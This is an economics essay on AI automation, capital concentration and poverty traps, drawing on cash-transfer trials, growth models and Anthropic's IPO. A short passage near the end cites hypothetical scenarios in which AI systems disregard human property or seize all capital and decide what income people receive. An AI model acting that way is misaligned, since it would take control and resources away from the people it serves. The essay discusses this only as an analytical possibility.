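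OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund, ran one of the largest trials of cash payments. It gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. They did not find better jobs. They became more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear overall rise in the number who started one. The payments had no significant effect on education, although younger recipients may have studied more.

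A companion study by Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients spent more, especially on housing, food and cars. They built up some savings but also took on more debt, so their net worth barely changed even though they received $36,000 over three years. This is discouraging, but it doesn't rule out a threshold, since $36,000 on the first day might have paid for things that $1,000 a month did not.

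A smaller German trial, which gave 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years, had a different result. The German Institute for Economic Research reported in 2025 that the recipients worked as many hours as the comparison group and saved considerably more. Most already had a job and a moderate income, so they may have needed less of the money for everyday expenses.

In poorer countries, by contrast, Crosta and colleagues found that cash made people more likely to work. One likely reason is that people there often use the cash to buy the stock or tools they need to work for themselves. Someone in Illinois who can already get a job doesn't need capital to start work, and may use extra money to work a little less.

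Cash could still help the next generation escape poverty, as it does in the Galor-Zeira model. GiveDirectly cites several US studies in which it seems to have done so. Children whose families received cash aid in the 1930s lived about a year longer and earned more as adults. Larger child tax credits raised children's later earnings by 1 to 2 percent. Children whose families received a share of the Eastern Cherokee casino's profits stayed in school longer.

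A more recent randomized trial, Baby's First Years, has been less encouraging. It gave some low-income American mothers $333 a month from their child's birth and others $20. By age four, the two groups of children did not differ significantly in language, self-control, behavior or brain activity. Effects could still appear later, as many did in the older studies. But even a lasting benefit to children would not show that their families had been below a threshold, because more money might help children at every level of income.

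### Relief and escape

Cash transfers may aim to support a family while they last or to lift it out of poverty for good, and the two aims call for different tests. A monthly payment that keeps a family fed has worked even if the family goes hungry again when the payments stop, but a one-off grant meant to end poverty has failed if the family goes hungry again once the money is spent.

The two purposes overlap when security encourages people to invest. In Bangladesh, BRAC promised farmers an emergency loan if their area flooded. Bandiera and colleagues report that the promise raised farm output by 19 percent, and by 35 percent in areas that did not flood, though only 3 to 5 percent of households took the loan. The farmers had needed protection from disaster more than capital. A dependable income might also give people the security to retrain or start a business.

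Most of the lasting gains in these trials also depended on people having something worth investing in. In Uganda, people without grants caught up by finding paid work, and in West Bengal, families with grants stayed ahead partly by sending members to work in distant cities. If AI greatly reduced demand for human labor, neither route would work as well, and a one-off grant would have to produce a lasting income from capital alone.

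## Who receives the income from AI today?

In rich countries, most income still comes from wages, so most people depend more on their work than on what they own. Capital income is distributed much more unequally than wages, and shares in AI companies are probably among its most concentrated sources. Many of the biggest gains from AI so far are increases in share prices, which give owners no cash until they sell.

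### Wages and jobs

Trammell and Patel report that the capital share in the US nonfarm business sector has recently risen as high as 44 percent, which leaves 56 percent for workers. Across the whole US economy, the capital share is lower and has changed less. AI can have caused only part of the shift, because the labor share was already falling decades before chatbots. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) studies a decline that goes back to 1980.

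Owners cannot spend the whole capital share, because some of it only replaces equipment that wears out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, lose 30 percent of their value a year, compared with a traditional rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. Suppose a data center's chips cost $100 million and earn $40 million in a year after wages and electricity. About $30 million of that only makes up for the chips' lost value, so the owners gain about $10 million. A rising capital share can therefore overstate how much richer the owners are getting.

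The evidence on jobs is mixed. In the US, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that another cause was at least partly responsible.

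The French pattern could arise if firms kept their existing staff but hired fewer beginners. Fewer openings for beginners would matter for poverty traps because people without wealth usually need a job before they can start saving. But a late start is not in itself a trap, and it will take years to see whether the young people who missed out on these jobs catch up.

### Who owns the capital?

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. They originally gave 0.83 for wealth, from a 2023 UBS report that is no longer online, but Trammell suspects that figure was wrong. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

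Stock ownership is even more unequal. Trammell and Patel found no direct estimate of its Gini coefficient, so they calculated one from the shares of publicly traded stock that different groups of US households owned in 2023. The last column of the table shows what each household would get if AI raised dividends by an average of $100 per household.

| Households, by wealth | Share of household-owned public stock | Extra dividends per household |
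|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54% | $5,400 |
| Next 9 percent | 39% | $433 |
| Next 40 percent | 6% | $15 |
| Poorest 50 percent | 1% | $2 |

If all households within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90. The actual coefficient must be at least that high, because evening out the holdings within a group can only lower it, though Trammell and Patel hesitate to call 0.90 a minimum.

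In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock, although that percentage had been falling. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to benefit little from automation.

These figures do not show that a threshold keeps poor people out of the stock market, since even a small sum can go into an index fund.

Small savers have more trouble buying into private companies than public ones. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. They compared the equity of closely held companies outside finance with corporate assets, using data from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. Closely held companies include many family businesses, so the rise does not measure the growth of AI startups alone.

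One explanation for the rise is that companies increasingly depend on technology that outsiders find hard to value. Large investors can send experts to examine it in private, but small investors cannot, and publishing the details might help competitors. These companies can therefore often get a better price by selling shares to a few large investors than to the public. Trammell and Patel expect this to continue, though they think AI could also make such companies easier to value.

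### Who owns the AI companies?

Some AI developers belong wholly or partly to companies whose shares anyone can buy. Google develops its own models, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was private until it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent at the listing. Neither stake carries voting rights. The seven co-founders keep control through a single share of a special class. Each also holds about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, and the founders have promised to give most of that away.

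Anthropic's early investors made large gains. Amazon had invested about $18 billion, and its shares were worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Google had invested about $23 billion before the offering and held shares worth about $137 billion, excluding the $10 billion of stock it bought alongside the offering. Returns like these can create a return gap, a difference between what large and small investors earn on each dollar of wealth. But Anthropic is an exceptional success, and large investors also lose money on private companies that fail, so one company's returns are not enough to measure the gap.

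Amazon and Google also earn money from Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses all the computing power. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which keep a fee on each sale. Some of what customers pay for Claude therefore goes to the shareholders of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, including people who hold shares through index funds.

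Trammell and Patel think much of the gain from AI may go to people other than its developers, as happened with earlier technologies. Most of the growth that railroads made possible, for example, went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheaper to transport, not to the railroads' owners.

### Can small savers buy in?

According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public. That was more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of stock at the same price to a group of companies that included Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia.

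Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the IPO shares for individual investors. That was at most about $16 billion of stock, or roughly 1 percent of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation. Savers who did not get shares at the IPO price of $83 had to pay the market price, which opened at $111.50 and slipped to about $107 by midday, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

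Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects more savers to own Anthropic shares over time without choosing them, through index funds, including those in 401(k) workplace retirement plans. This weakens Trammell and Patel's complaint that the public cannot invest in AI startups. But Anthropic was already worth $965 billion when it filed for its IPO around the start of June, so the public missed most of its growth up to that point.

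OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*), but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

A stock market listing helps only people who have money to invest. Others would get a stake only if someone gave them one, for example through a public fund.

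### Paper gains and actual income

Anthropic's cash flow is small relative to its valuation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's IPO documents, Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. At that rate, its annual cash flow would be about half a percent of its valuation at the offer price.

Anthropic also reported a loss of about $80 billion for the same six months, which Mowshowitz attributes to the rising value of its shares. The company had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Neither figure alone is a good guide to what its owners will eventually earn.

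Lichtenberg reports that Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its private stake. Such gains can sharply increase a company's reported profits even if its customers pay it no more than before. National income statistics leave these gains out, so the gains do not raise the measured capital share.

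Shareholders can turn a paper gain into cash by selling, but the price depends on what buyers expect Anthropic to earn. Some analysts expect much less than the market does. Constantin notes that in October the research firm New Constructs said the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its valuation at the IPO.

### How automation raises the return to wealth

Automation could also benefit owners by raising the return on their wealth. In many textbook models this effect is temporary, because a higher return leads people to save more. Capital then becomes more plentiful, and the return falls until it again equals the rate at which people discount the future.

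Moll and colleagues get a different result by assuming that fortunes do not last. In their model, households occasionally lose all their wealth, for example because an owner dies without passing it on. Because fortunes keep disappearing, people will hold more capital only if it earns a higher return. When automation increases the demand for capital, the return therefore rises permanently. In the simplest version,

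r − ρ = p × σ × α,

where r is the return on wealth, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, p is the yearly rate at which fortunes disappear, σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time, and α is the capital share after depreciation.

Suppose p is 4 percent and σ is 2. If automation raises α from 25 to 35 percent, the return rises from 2 to 2.8 percentage points above the discount rate. Between losses, a household's wealth, including the value of its future wages, grows by p × α a year, which rises from 1 to 1.4 percent.

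This small difference has a large effect on the number of great fortunes. Among households with the same wage, the fraction with at least x times the starting level of wealth is x^(−1/α). If α is 25 percent, 1 household in 10,000 has at least ten times the starting level, and if α is 35 percent, about 14 do.

Some of the productivity gain from AI goes to owners of capital as a higher return, which leaves less for wages. Workers whose tasks machines take over may earn less than before.

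The historical evidence partly supports this account. Interest rates on US government bonds have fallen since 1980, but Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' overall wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Their simulation of the automation of routine jobs reproduced about 75 percent of the actual rise in income inequality at the top. However, they chose the amount of automation to match the fall in labor's share of income over the period. The simulation therefore shows how much of the rise in inequality automation could explain if it caused that fall, but not whether it did.

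This mechanism widens inequality without creating a poverty trap. In the basic model, every household earns the same return, so a household that loses everything can start saving again on the same terms as any other.

### Smaller wage gaps and larger wealth gaps

Earlier automation mostly replaced routine work, whereas AI can also do many tasks in well-paid office jobs. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines what this could mean for inequality in the UK, using survey data collected from 28,588 employees between 2016 and early 2020. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of the income distribution were in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile.

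The highest-paid workers also owned the most wealth and held more of it in risky assets such as company shares. AI could therefore reduce their wages while raising the return on their investments.

Rockall and colleagues adapted the model by Moll and colleagues to estimate the combined effect. The table shows the estimated change in each Gini coefficient, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Technology | Wage inequality | Wealth inequality |
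|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine work | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |

These are projections from data that predate ChatGPT. Rockall and colleagues assumed that AI would spread about as much as earlier automation had, and that workers in exposed jobs would lose tasks to it. When they allowed AI to make some of these workers more productive, high earners lost less and low earners gained less or lost. Wage inequality then fell less, if at all, but wealth inequality still rose markedly.

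The wealth result also depends on Moll and colleagues' assumption that automation permanently raises the return on capital, so the two papers are not independent evidence for that mechanism.

### Higher wages but a smaller share

Workers can earn more even as their share of income falls. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which AI capital does work that people used to do, while ordinary capital, such as buildings and equipment, makes both people and AI more productive.

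Suppose output is 20 times the square root of the product of ordinary capital and labor, and labor includes the work that AI does. With human labor fixed at 1, no AI and 0.64 units of ordinary capital, output is 16 and workers receive half of it, or 8. Now suppose AI adds three units of labor and ordinary capital grows to 5.76. Output rises to 96 and wages to 12. Workers earn 50 percent more, but their share of output falls from 50 to 12.5 percent because AI's owners receive the pay for its labor.

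Wages rise in this example because ordinary capital grows faster than labor, including the labor done by AI. Caballero's model also has a phase in which the two grow at the same rate. Wages then stay flat while workers' share of income falls, so workers might wait a long time for the gains.

In the model, the economy as a whole has a low and a high steady state, with a threshold between them. As owners get richer, they save a larger share of their income and accept a lower return, which helps sustain a larger capital stock. But investors who value companies correctly will not pay enough to start the move from the low state to the high one. An overoptimistic boom can move the economy to the high state if enough data centers and other capital are in place before share prices fall. Otherwise, the economy returns to the low state.

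Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so the model does not show whether today's boom is large enough or will last long enough. It does show that a fall in AI share prices would not necessarily reverse the shift in income towards capital, because the data centers would still be there.

The investors who finance the boom bear the losses when prices fall. In the model, these investors are all capitalists because Caballero assumes that workers own nothing. In reality, they could include small savers who bought AI shares after most of the early gains had gone to others.

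## What happens to wages and wealth if machines can do most work?

The effect on wages and wealth depends on whether any essential work still needs people. If some does, wages could rise a great deal and workers could keep much of national income. If none does, nearly all income would eventually go to owners of capital, although wages would not necessarily fall. Inequality would then depend mostly on how much owners save, what returns they earn and what they leave to their children.

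### Why more capital has usually raised wages

A worker with better tools produces more, so firms that accumulate tools compete for people to use them. This competition raises wages in Trammell and Patel's hammer example.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that capital's share of income has long tended to rise as the rich accumulate more of it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy. They also note that most innovations save labor. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, improving the robots by 1 percent would be worth ten times as much as improving the workers by 1 percent. Inventors' focus on labor therefore suggests that labor is the scarce input.

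Piketty's main counterexample is mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was unusually low relative to output, yet capital's share of income dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily in those years, which could explain the dip.

None of this evidence covers machines that can work without people. Trammell and Patel expect such machines to stay useful no matter how many there are, which would make Piketty's account correct.

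### Tools, partial automation and full automation

Growiec and colleagues set out the possibilities in a model where output, Y, requires physical capital, K, and cognitive work, S. Physical capital includes chips and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines. People, H, and AI software, AI, both supply cognitive work:

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

The weights α and β set the importance of each input. Because θ is below zero, capital and cognitive work are gross complements, so a lot of one is of little use without the other. The parameter ω determines how well AI replaces people. If ω is below zero, AI is a tool that needs a person, and if it is between zero and one, AI can do all the essential cognitive work alone.

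The table shows who gets the income under made-up values: α is one third, β is 0.9 and θ is −1. The economy starts with one unit each of capital, human work and AI. The value of ω is −1 when AI is a tool and 1 under full automation.

| Situation | Output | Owners of physical capital | Workers | Owners of AI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| AI as a tool: 100 times the AI, 1.1 times the capital | 1.1 | 33% | 67% | 0.1% |
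| Full automation: 100 times the AI, 5 times the capital | 7.8 | 52% | 4% | 44% |
| Full automation: 10,000 times the AI, 50 times the capital | 136 | 91% | less than 0.1% | 9% |

When AI is a tool, a hundredfold increase in AI raises output by only 11 percent, because the number of people using it stays the same. AI becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, and wages rise by 23 percent.

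Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone but not others. Suppose a legal case takes ten hours of work and AI takes over nine of them. A lawyer can now handle ten cases in the time one used to take, but adding more AI won't let her handle an eleventh. Output rises much more than when AI is only a tool, and AI's owners may take a large share for longer. But Growiec and colleagues find that labor's share settles at a stable level in the long run, as it does when AI is a tool.

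With full automation, the owners of AI software gain most at first. But because software is easier to copy than hardware, chips and robots eventually become the scarce input and their owners collect most of the income. Software owners' temporary gain depends on how much existing machinery AI can operate. In the table's example, wages fall by about half at the first stage and by 98 percent at the second.

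The capital share approaches 100 percent only if cognitive work keeps growing faster than hardware. Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. Under their equations, the capital share would then level off and software owners would keep a share of income, but labor's share would still fall towards zero.

### Would a few human tasks keep wages high?

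The case of partial automation supports the common argument that a few tasks needing people would be enough to keep wages high, but Ray and Mookherjee (2021) show in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* that this depends on what consumers buy. They call an industry "protected" if it cannot produce anything without people, and give live music and handmade pottery as possible examples.

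As machines make other goods cheaper, concerts become relatively more expensive. Suppose people spend 100 on concerts and the price doubles. If attendance falls by 30 percent, spending rises to 140, but if attendance falls by 60 percent, spending drops to 80. Ray and Mookherjee find that labor's long-run share of income cannot exceed the share of spending that goes to industries protected from automation. If people cut back sharply when prices rise, both shares fall towards zero. Even a protected industry may need fewer workers per customer, since one musician can play to a larger audience.

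Trammell and Patel similarly argue that automation is full once every job has a machine-made alternative that customers regard as a fairly close substitute, even if machines do not do every job that people do. A machine can never be a human violinist, but this protects violinists' incomes only if listeners care about the difference.

New products could also protect workers if people made them first and machines took over later. Ray and Mookherjee construct an example in which spending spreads to new goods faster than automation reaches them, so labor keeps a lasting share of income. They think this is unlikely, because consumers would have to keep shifting spending towards goods that are hard to automate, even as those goods became more expensive.

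Growiec and colleagues expect large raises for people whose work is essential and hard to automate, while people in fully automatable jobs would earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. In the short run, a shortage of robots could favor manual workers over office workers.

### How wages can rise while labor's share vanishes

In Ray and Mookherjee's main model, machines can do every task, but firms use them only when machines cost less than people. As savers accumulate capital, machines become cheaper relative to workers and firms automate more. Labor's share of income can therefore fall towards zero without any new inventions, and even if capital and labor are hard to substitute for each other within each industry.

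The result requires robots to be productive enough to build more robots without human help. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is a robot that does half as much work as a person. If robots do less than that, nobody builds them and labor keeps half of national income. If they do more, their price has a ceiling however high wages go. For a robot as productive as a person, that ceiling is about 5.8 times the rental price of other machines. If building robots still requires people, higher wages also raise the price of robots, which slows automation and preserves labor's share.

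Wages can still grow without limit if people remain very productive in some occupations and the cost of moving into them is limited. Suppose workers start with 60 percent of income, wages grow by 1 percent a year and capital income grows by 4 percent. After a century, wages have nearly tripled, but workers receive only 7 percent of income.

Ray and Mookherjee stress that their model does not predict inequality between individuals. Workers who also owned a typical amount of capital would share in its growth.

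In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) worry more about absolute losses. In their model, machines replace workers perfectly, and in the short run each new machine shifts some income from workers to the owners of traditional capital.

For example, suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labor, and an economy has 100 units of capital and 100 workers. Output is 100, of which workers get 50. If the economy adds machines that do the work of 44 people, output rises to 120, but workers' income falls to about 42. The owners of traditional capital get 60, up from 50, and the machines' owners get the other 18.

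If traditional capital then grows to 144, workers' income recovers to 50. But Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a growing economy will probably run short of something nobody can produce more of, such as land, and that the owners of that resource will collect all the gains. Growiec and colleagues expect hardware to be the scarce input instead. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources now account for about 5 percent of income, and think this share could stay low for a long time even if it eventually rises to 100 percent.

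Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that innovators gain because they can charge more than their inventions cost to develop. If people could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, they note, the winners would now owe the losers compensation. Nobody could buy such insurance, so workers may lose from an invention that raises total output.

### When the young earn too little to save

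Lower wages also affect how much capital the next generation has. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models an economy in which everyone starts as an unskilled worker, saves part of their wage, and invests the savings in machines and in their own skills. In old age they live on the income from both. Better machines replace the young but make skilled older workers more productive.

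In the paper's example, machines suddenly become ten times as productive. The table gives each generation's wages and the consumption that follows from the paper's figures.

| Generation | Wage when young | Consumption when young | Consumption when old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5.10 | 2.55 | 13.0 |
| Already old when machines improve | 5.10 | 2.55 | 49.4 |
| Young when machines improve | 2.53 | 1.27 | 25.7 |
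| All later generations | 2.03 | 1.02 | 20.6 |

People who already own machines and skills get a windfall, while later generations start adult life with lower wages. On the paper's measure of lifetime well-being, which gives heavy weight to hardship in youth, those generations are about a fifth worse off than people were before the change. But they consume more over their lifetimes, so the loss depends on how much a poor start matters compared with a richer old age.

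Sachs and Kotlikoff describe a downward spiral in which low wages reduce saving and investment, which lowers the next generation's wages further. The example only partly supports this. After the initial jump, output falls by more than half as saving declines. The wage falls to 2.03 as soon as investors have shifted from skills to machines, but further declines in saving do not lower it.

The young lose only if machines replace them much more easily than they replace skilled workers. With ε for how easily one input replaces another, the condition for wages to fall is

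ε(machines and unskilled workers) > ε(their joint output and skilled workers) / θ,

where θ here is skilled workers' share of income. If that share is 0.4 and the second ε is 0.8, the first must be above 2. AI may not fit this pattern, because it can also do much of what experienced office workers do. Older workers would then lose wages too, and only their machines would bring them a windfall.

A later model weakens the pessimistic conclusion. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that better robots are more likely to harm the young and future generations when saving is low. Under some assumptions, small improvements in robots leave people worse off in the long run while large ones leave them better off, so an economy could go through a bad period before reaching a good one.

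### Would people keep accumulating capital?

Albrecht accepts that AI could make capital a better substitute for labor and raise capital's share of income, but he doubts that the share would approach 100 percent. That could happen if people had no comparative advantage over machines in any task. Otherwise, capital would have to grow faster than labor forever, and savers would have to keep finding it worthwhile to invest more.

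Fast progress makes this harder because existing equipment becomes obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent reward for waiting, accumulation continues only while each $100 million of hardware earns more than $33 million a year after running costs. If the return fell below that level, Albrecht thinks the capital share might settle at 60 or 70 percent, which would be a huge change but still leave workers with a substantial income.

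Rapid obsolescence is less of an obstacle than this calculation implies. A chip still works after a better one lowers its value, and the next dollar of savings buys more computing power than the last. Investors can therefore lose a lot on old chips while total computing power keeps growing.

Ray and Mookherjee's model has a requirement much like Albrecht's. Machines that build machines limit the cost of new capital, which sets a minimum return on it. If a machine never costs more than two and a half years' rent, the return never falls below 40 percent before depreciation, which meets Albrecht's requirement. If it costs four years' rent, the return is 25 percent and growth stops. Nobody yet knows how many years' rent a machine would cost in an automated economy, but that number could matter more than how capable the machines are.

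Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Albrecht's questions about substitution miss the point, because Trammell and Patel are discussing a world where machines have already replaced labor. But Albrecht is mostly interested in the decades before that, when people still depend on wages, and he warns that a capital tax could hurt them. If savers refuse to accept a lower return, they respond to the tax by investing less, and wages fall because workers have less capital to work with.

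### How fortunes could keep growing apart

A capital share near 100 percent would not by itself make inequality grow forever. Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for income would then stabilize at perhaps 0.95 if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the coefficient to rise above 0.95 because people's saving rates and returns will differ.

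Suppose two families start with equal wealth and live entirely on a 10 percent return. One saves half its income and the other saves 90 percent. After fifty years, the first family is 11 times as rich as it was, and the second is 74 times as rich. If the second family earned 12 percent instead, it would be 169 times as rich. Today, when big savers accumulate capital, returns fall and wages rise, which helps people with little capital, but this would stop under full automation.

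Large investors can earn more partly because they can afford to investigate private companies. Piketty found that from 1980 to 2010, the largest US university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Small investors' access to companies could also get worse as inequality grows. Companies go public partly to raise money from more people, but if a few investors owned nearly everything, raising money from everyone else would hardly be worth the trouble.

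AI could also narrow the return gap, for example by pooling small savings more cheaply. Trammell and Patel do not claim to know which effect will be larger, but they think the gap is unlikely to disappear.

New companies currently bring some turnover among the rich, because founders and early employees own shares in a successful startup and investors cannot keep all the gains. If AI systems could start and run companies, the entrepreneur would itself be capital, and its owners would also collect the gains that now go to founders.

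Inheritance would then become the main route to wealth. Most people now save from their wages, which gives each generation a chance to catch up with its parents. Without significant wages, a young person's wealth would depend on how much their parents had per child and what share they passed on. Parents with $10 million would leave each child $2.5 million if they split half of it between two children or all of it among four.

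Families have often spent down their fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect more families to preserve theirs with trusts that restrict what heirs can spend. Charitable foundations could also grow very large. US law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, which would do little to limit their growth if returns were many times higher.

Willingness to take risks would matter too. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 80 percent or lose 60 percent each year. Its average return is 10 percent, but someone who invests everything in it will be down 28 percent after one good year and one bad year. Someone who invests a fifth of their wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash will be up 2 percent. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to put at risk to maximize long-run growth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and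 has the same investment opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule will eventually own almost everything.

This argument is strongest as an account of what would happen if wealth accumulated for generations without interruption. Wars, expropriation, family disputes and bad investments have broken up many fortunes. Trammell and Patel's conclusion depends on AI making such shocks rare and on governments not redistributing much.

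### Would people still own the machines?

Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he finds those assumptions implausible. He asks why people would keep their property, or control over their investments, in a world where machines surpass them at everything. If AI systems could own assets, the systems that invested best would accumulate capital faster than any person could. If AI systems could not own assets, they might have little reason to respect human property. He also quotes the technology writer Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to think that AI this capable would remain under human control and subject to today's property laws.

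Growiec and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate capital of their own. The AI-owned part of the economy grows so much faster than the human-owned part that the human share tends towards zero. Inequality among people may rise at first and then decline, because income that would have made some people enormously rich goes to the AI systems instead. In another scenario, AI systems seize all the capital and decide how much income people receive, if any.

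## Would people without capital be trapped, or only left behind?

People without capital would be trapped if their wages fell below the cost of living and nobody made up the difference. If their wages stayed above living costs, they could still save and invest, so they would fall behind the rich but not be trapped. The best-known papers on AI and inequality do not settle which is more likely, because none of them includes a level of wealth below which a household cannot build up more.

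### Inequality without a threshold

Trammell and Patel explain why wealth gaps would widen, but in their account a family with a small stake can still get richer, though more slowly than a family with a large one. Growiec and colleagues take unequal ownership as given and leave out nonconvexities, the jumps and steep stretches that create thresholds.

Two other models follow individual households. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes that some households earn higher returns than others, typically about 5 percentage points above or below the average. A household keeps about 92 percent of its advantage each year, so half is gone after about eight years. Without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1 percent own about 24 percent of all wealth. Wealth stops concentrating because wage earners keep saving and buying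 shares, so the result depends on wages being high enough to save from.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that move at random between low and high skills. In a deliberately harsh scenario, automation makes it harder to move up, and about 69 percent of households end up with low skills. Households still move up and down, though, and none is stuck permanently. One reason is that a poor household in the model can always consume a little less and save, whereas a real one cannot cut its spending below the cost of food and rent.

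Models that combine automation with a threshold come from research on poverty traps. In one version of the growth model in *Wariness and Poverty Traps* (2025), an economy needs more starting capital to avoid a trap when machines can produce more of its goods. That threshold applies to a whole economy, not to individual households.

### A threshold made of living costs

A simple illustration shows when a household would face a threshold. Suppose its wealth, W, changes each year by

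rW + w − c,

where r is the return on its investments, w is its yearly wage and c is the basic cost of living. The household spends only c and invests whatever is left. If w is above c, wealth grows from any starting point, even zero. (If the two are exactly equal, the household needs a little wealth to begin with.) If w is below c, investment income has to cover the shortfall, and wealth grows only if it starts above

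(c − w) / r.

If a household has living costs of $20,000 a year and earns $5,000 in wages, its investments must cover the remaining $15,000. At a 10 percent return, the threshold is $150,000. A household with $160,000 earns $16,000 from its investments and has $161,000 a year later. A household with $140,000 earns $14,000 and drops to $139,000. After 28 years, the first household has about $294,000 and the second has less than $6,000.

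| Living costs | Wage | Return | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $5,000 | 3% | $500,000 |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | 10% | $150,000 |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | 50% | $30,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | 10% | $200,000 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| $20,000 | $21,000 | Any | None |

Higher returns lower the threshold, so AI could help people as savers even if it hurts them as workers. If AI cut the wage from $5,000 to nothing but raised the return from 3 to 10 percent, the threshold would fall from $500,000 to $200,000. That would put a household with $300,000 above the threshold but would not help one with no savings.

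Lower living costs help even more. Halving them from $20,000 to $10,000 cuts the threshold by two thirds, and if they fell below $5,000 the trap would disappear. Owning a home also lowers the threshold. A house earns no income for a family that lives in it, but if it saves them $7,000 a year in rent, the threshold at a 10 percent return falls from $150,000 to $80,000.

A household that runs out of wealth has $5,000 to meet $20,000 of basic needs. That is absolute poverty, so this case meets the definition of a poverty trap. Aid could keep the household alive without freeing it from the trap. If a government topped up the household's income to exactly $20,000, and only while it had no savings, the household would still have nothing to invest.

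*Subsidising Inclusive Insurance to Reduce Poverty* (2021) uses a similar threshold in a model of low-income households. It defines "critical capital" as the amount needed to sustain a basic income forever, and it focuses on the risk that a sudden loss will push a household below that level. The same risk exists here, since a 20 percent fall in share prices would leave a household that has $180,000 in shares with $144,000, which is below the $150,000 threshold.

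### Why a loan would not help

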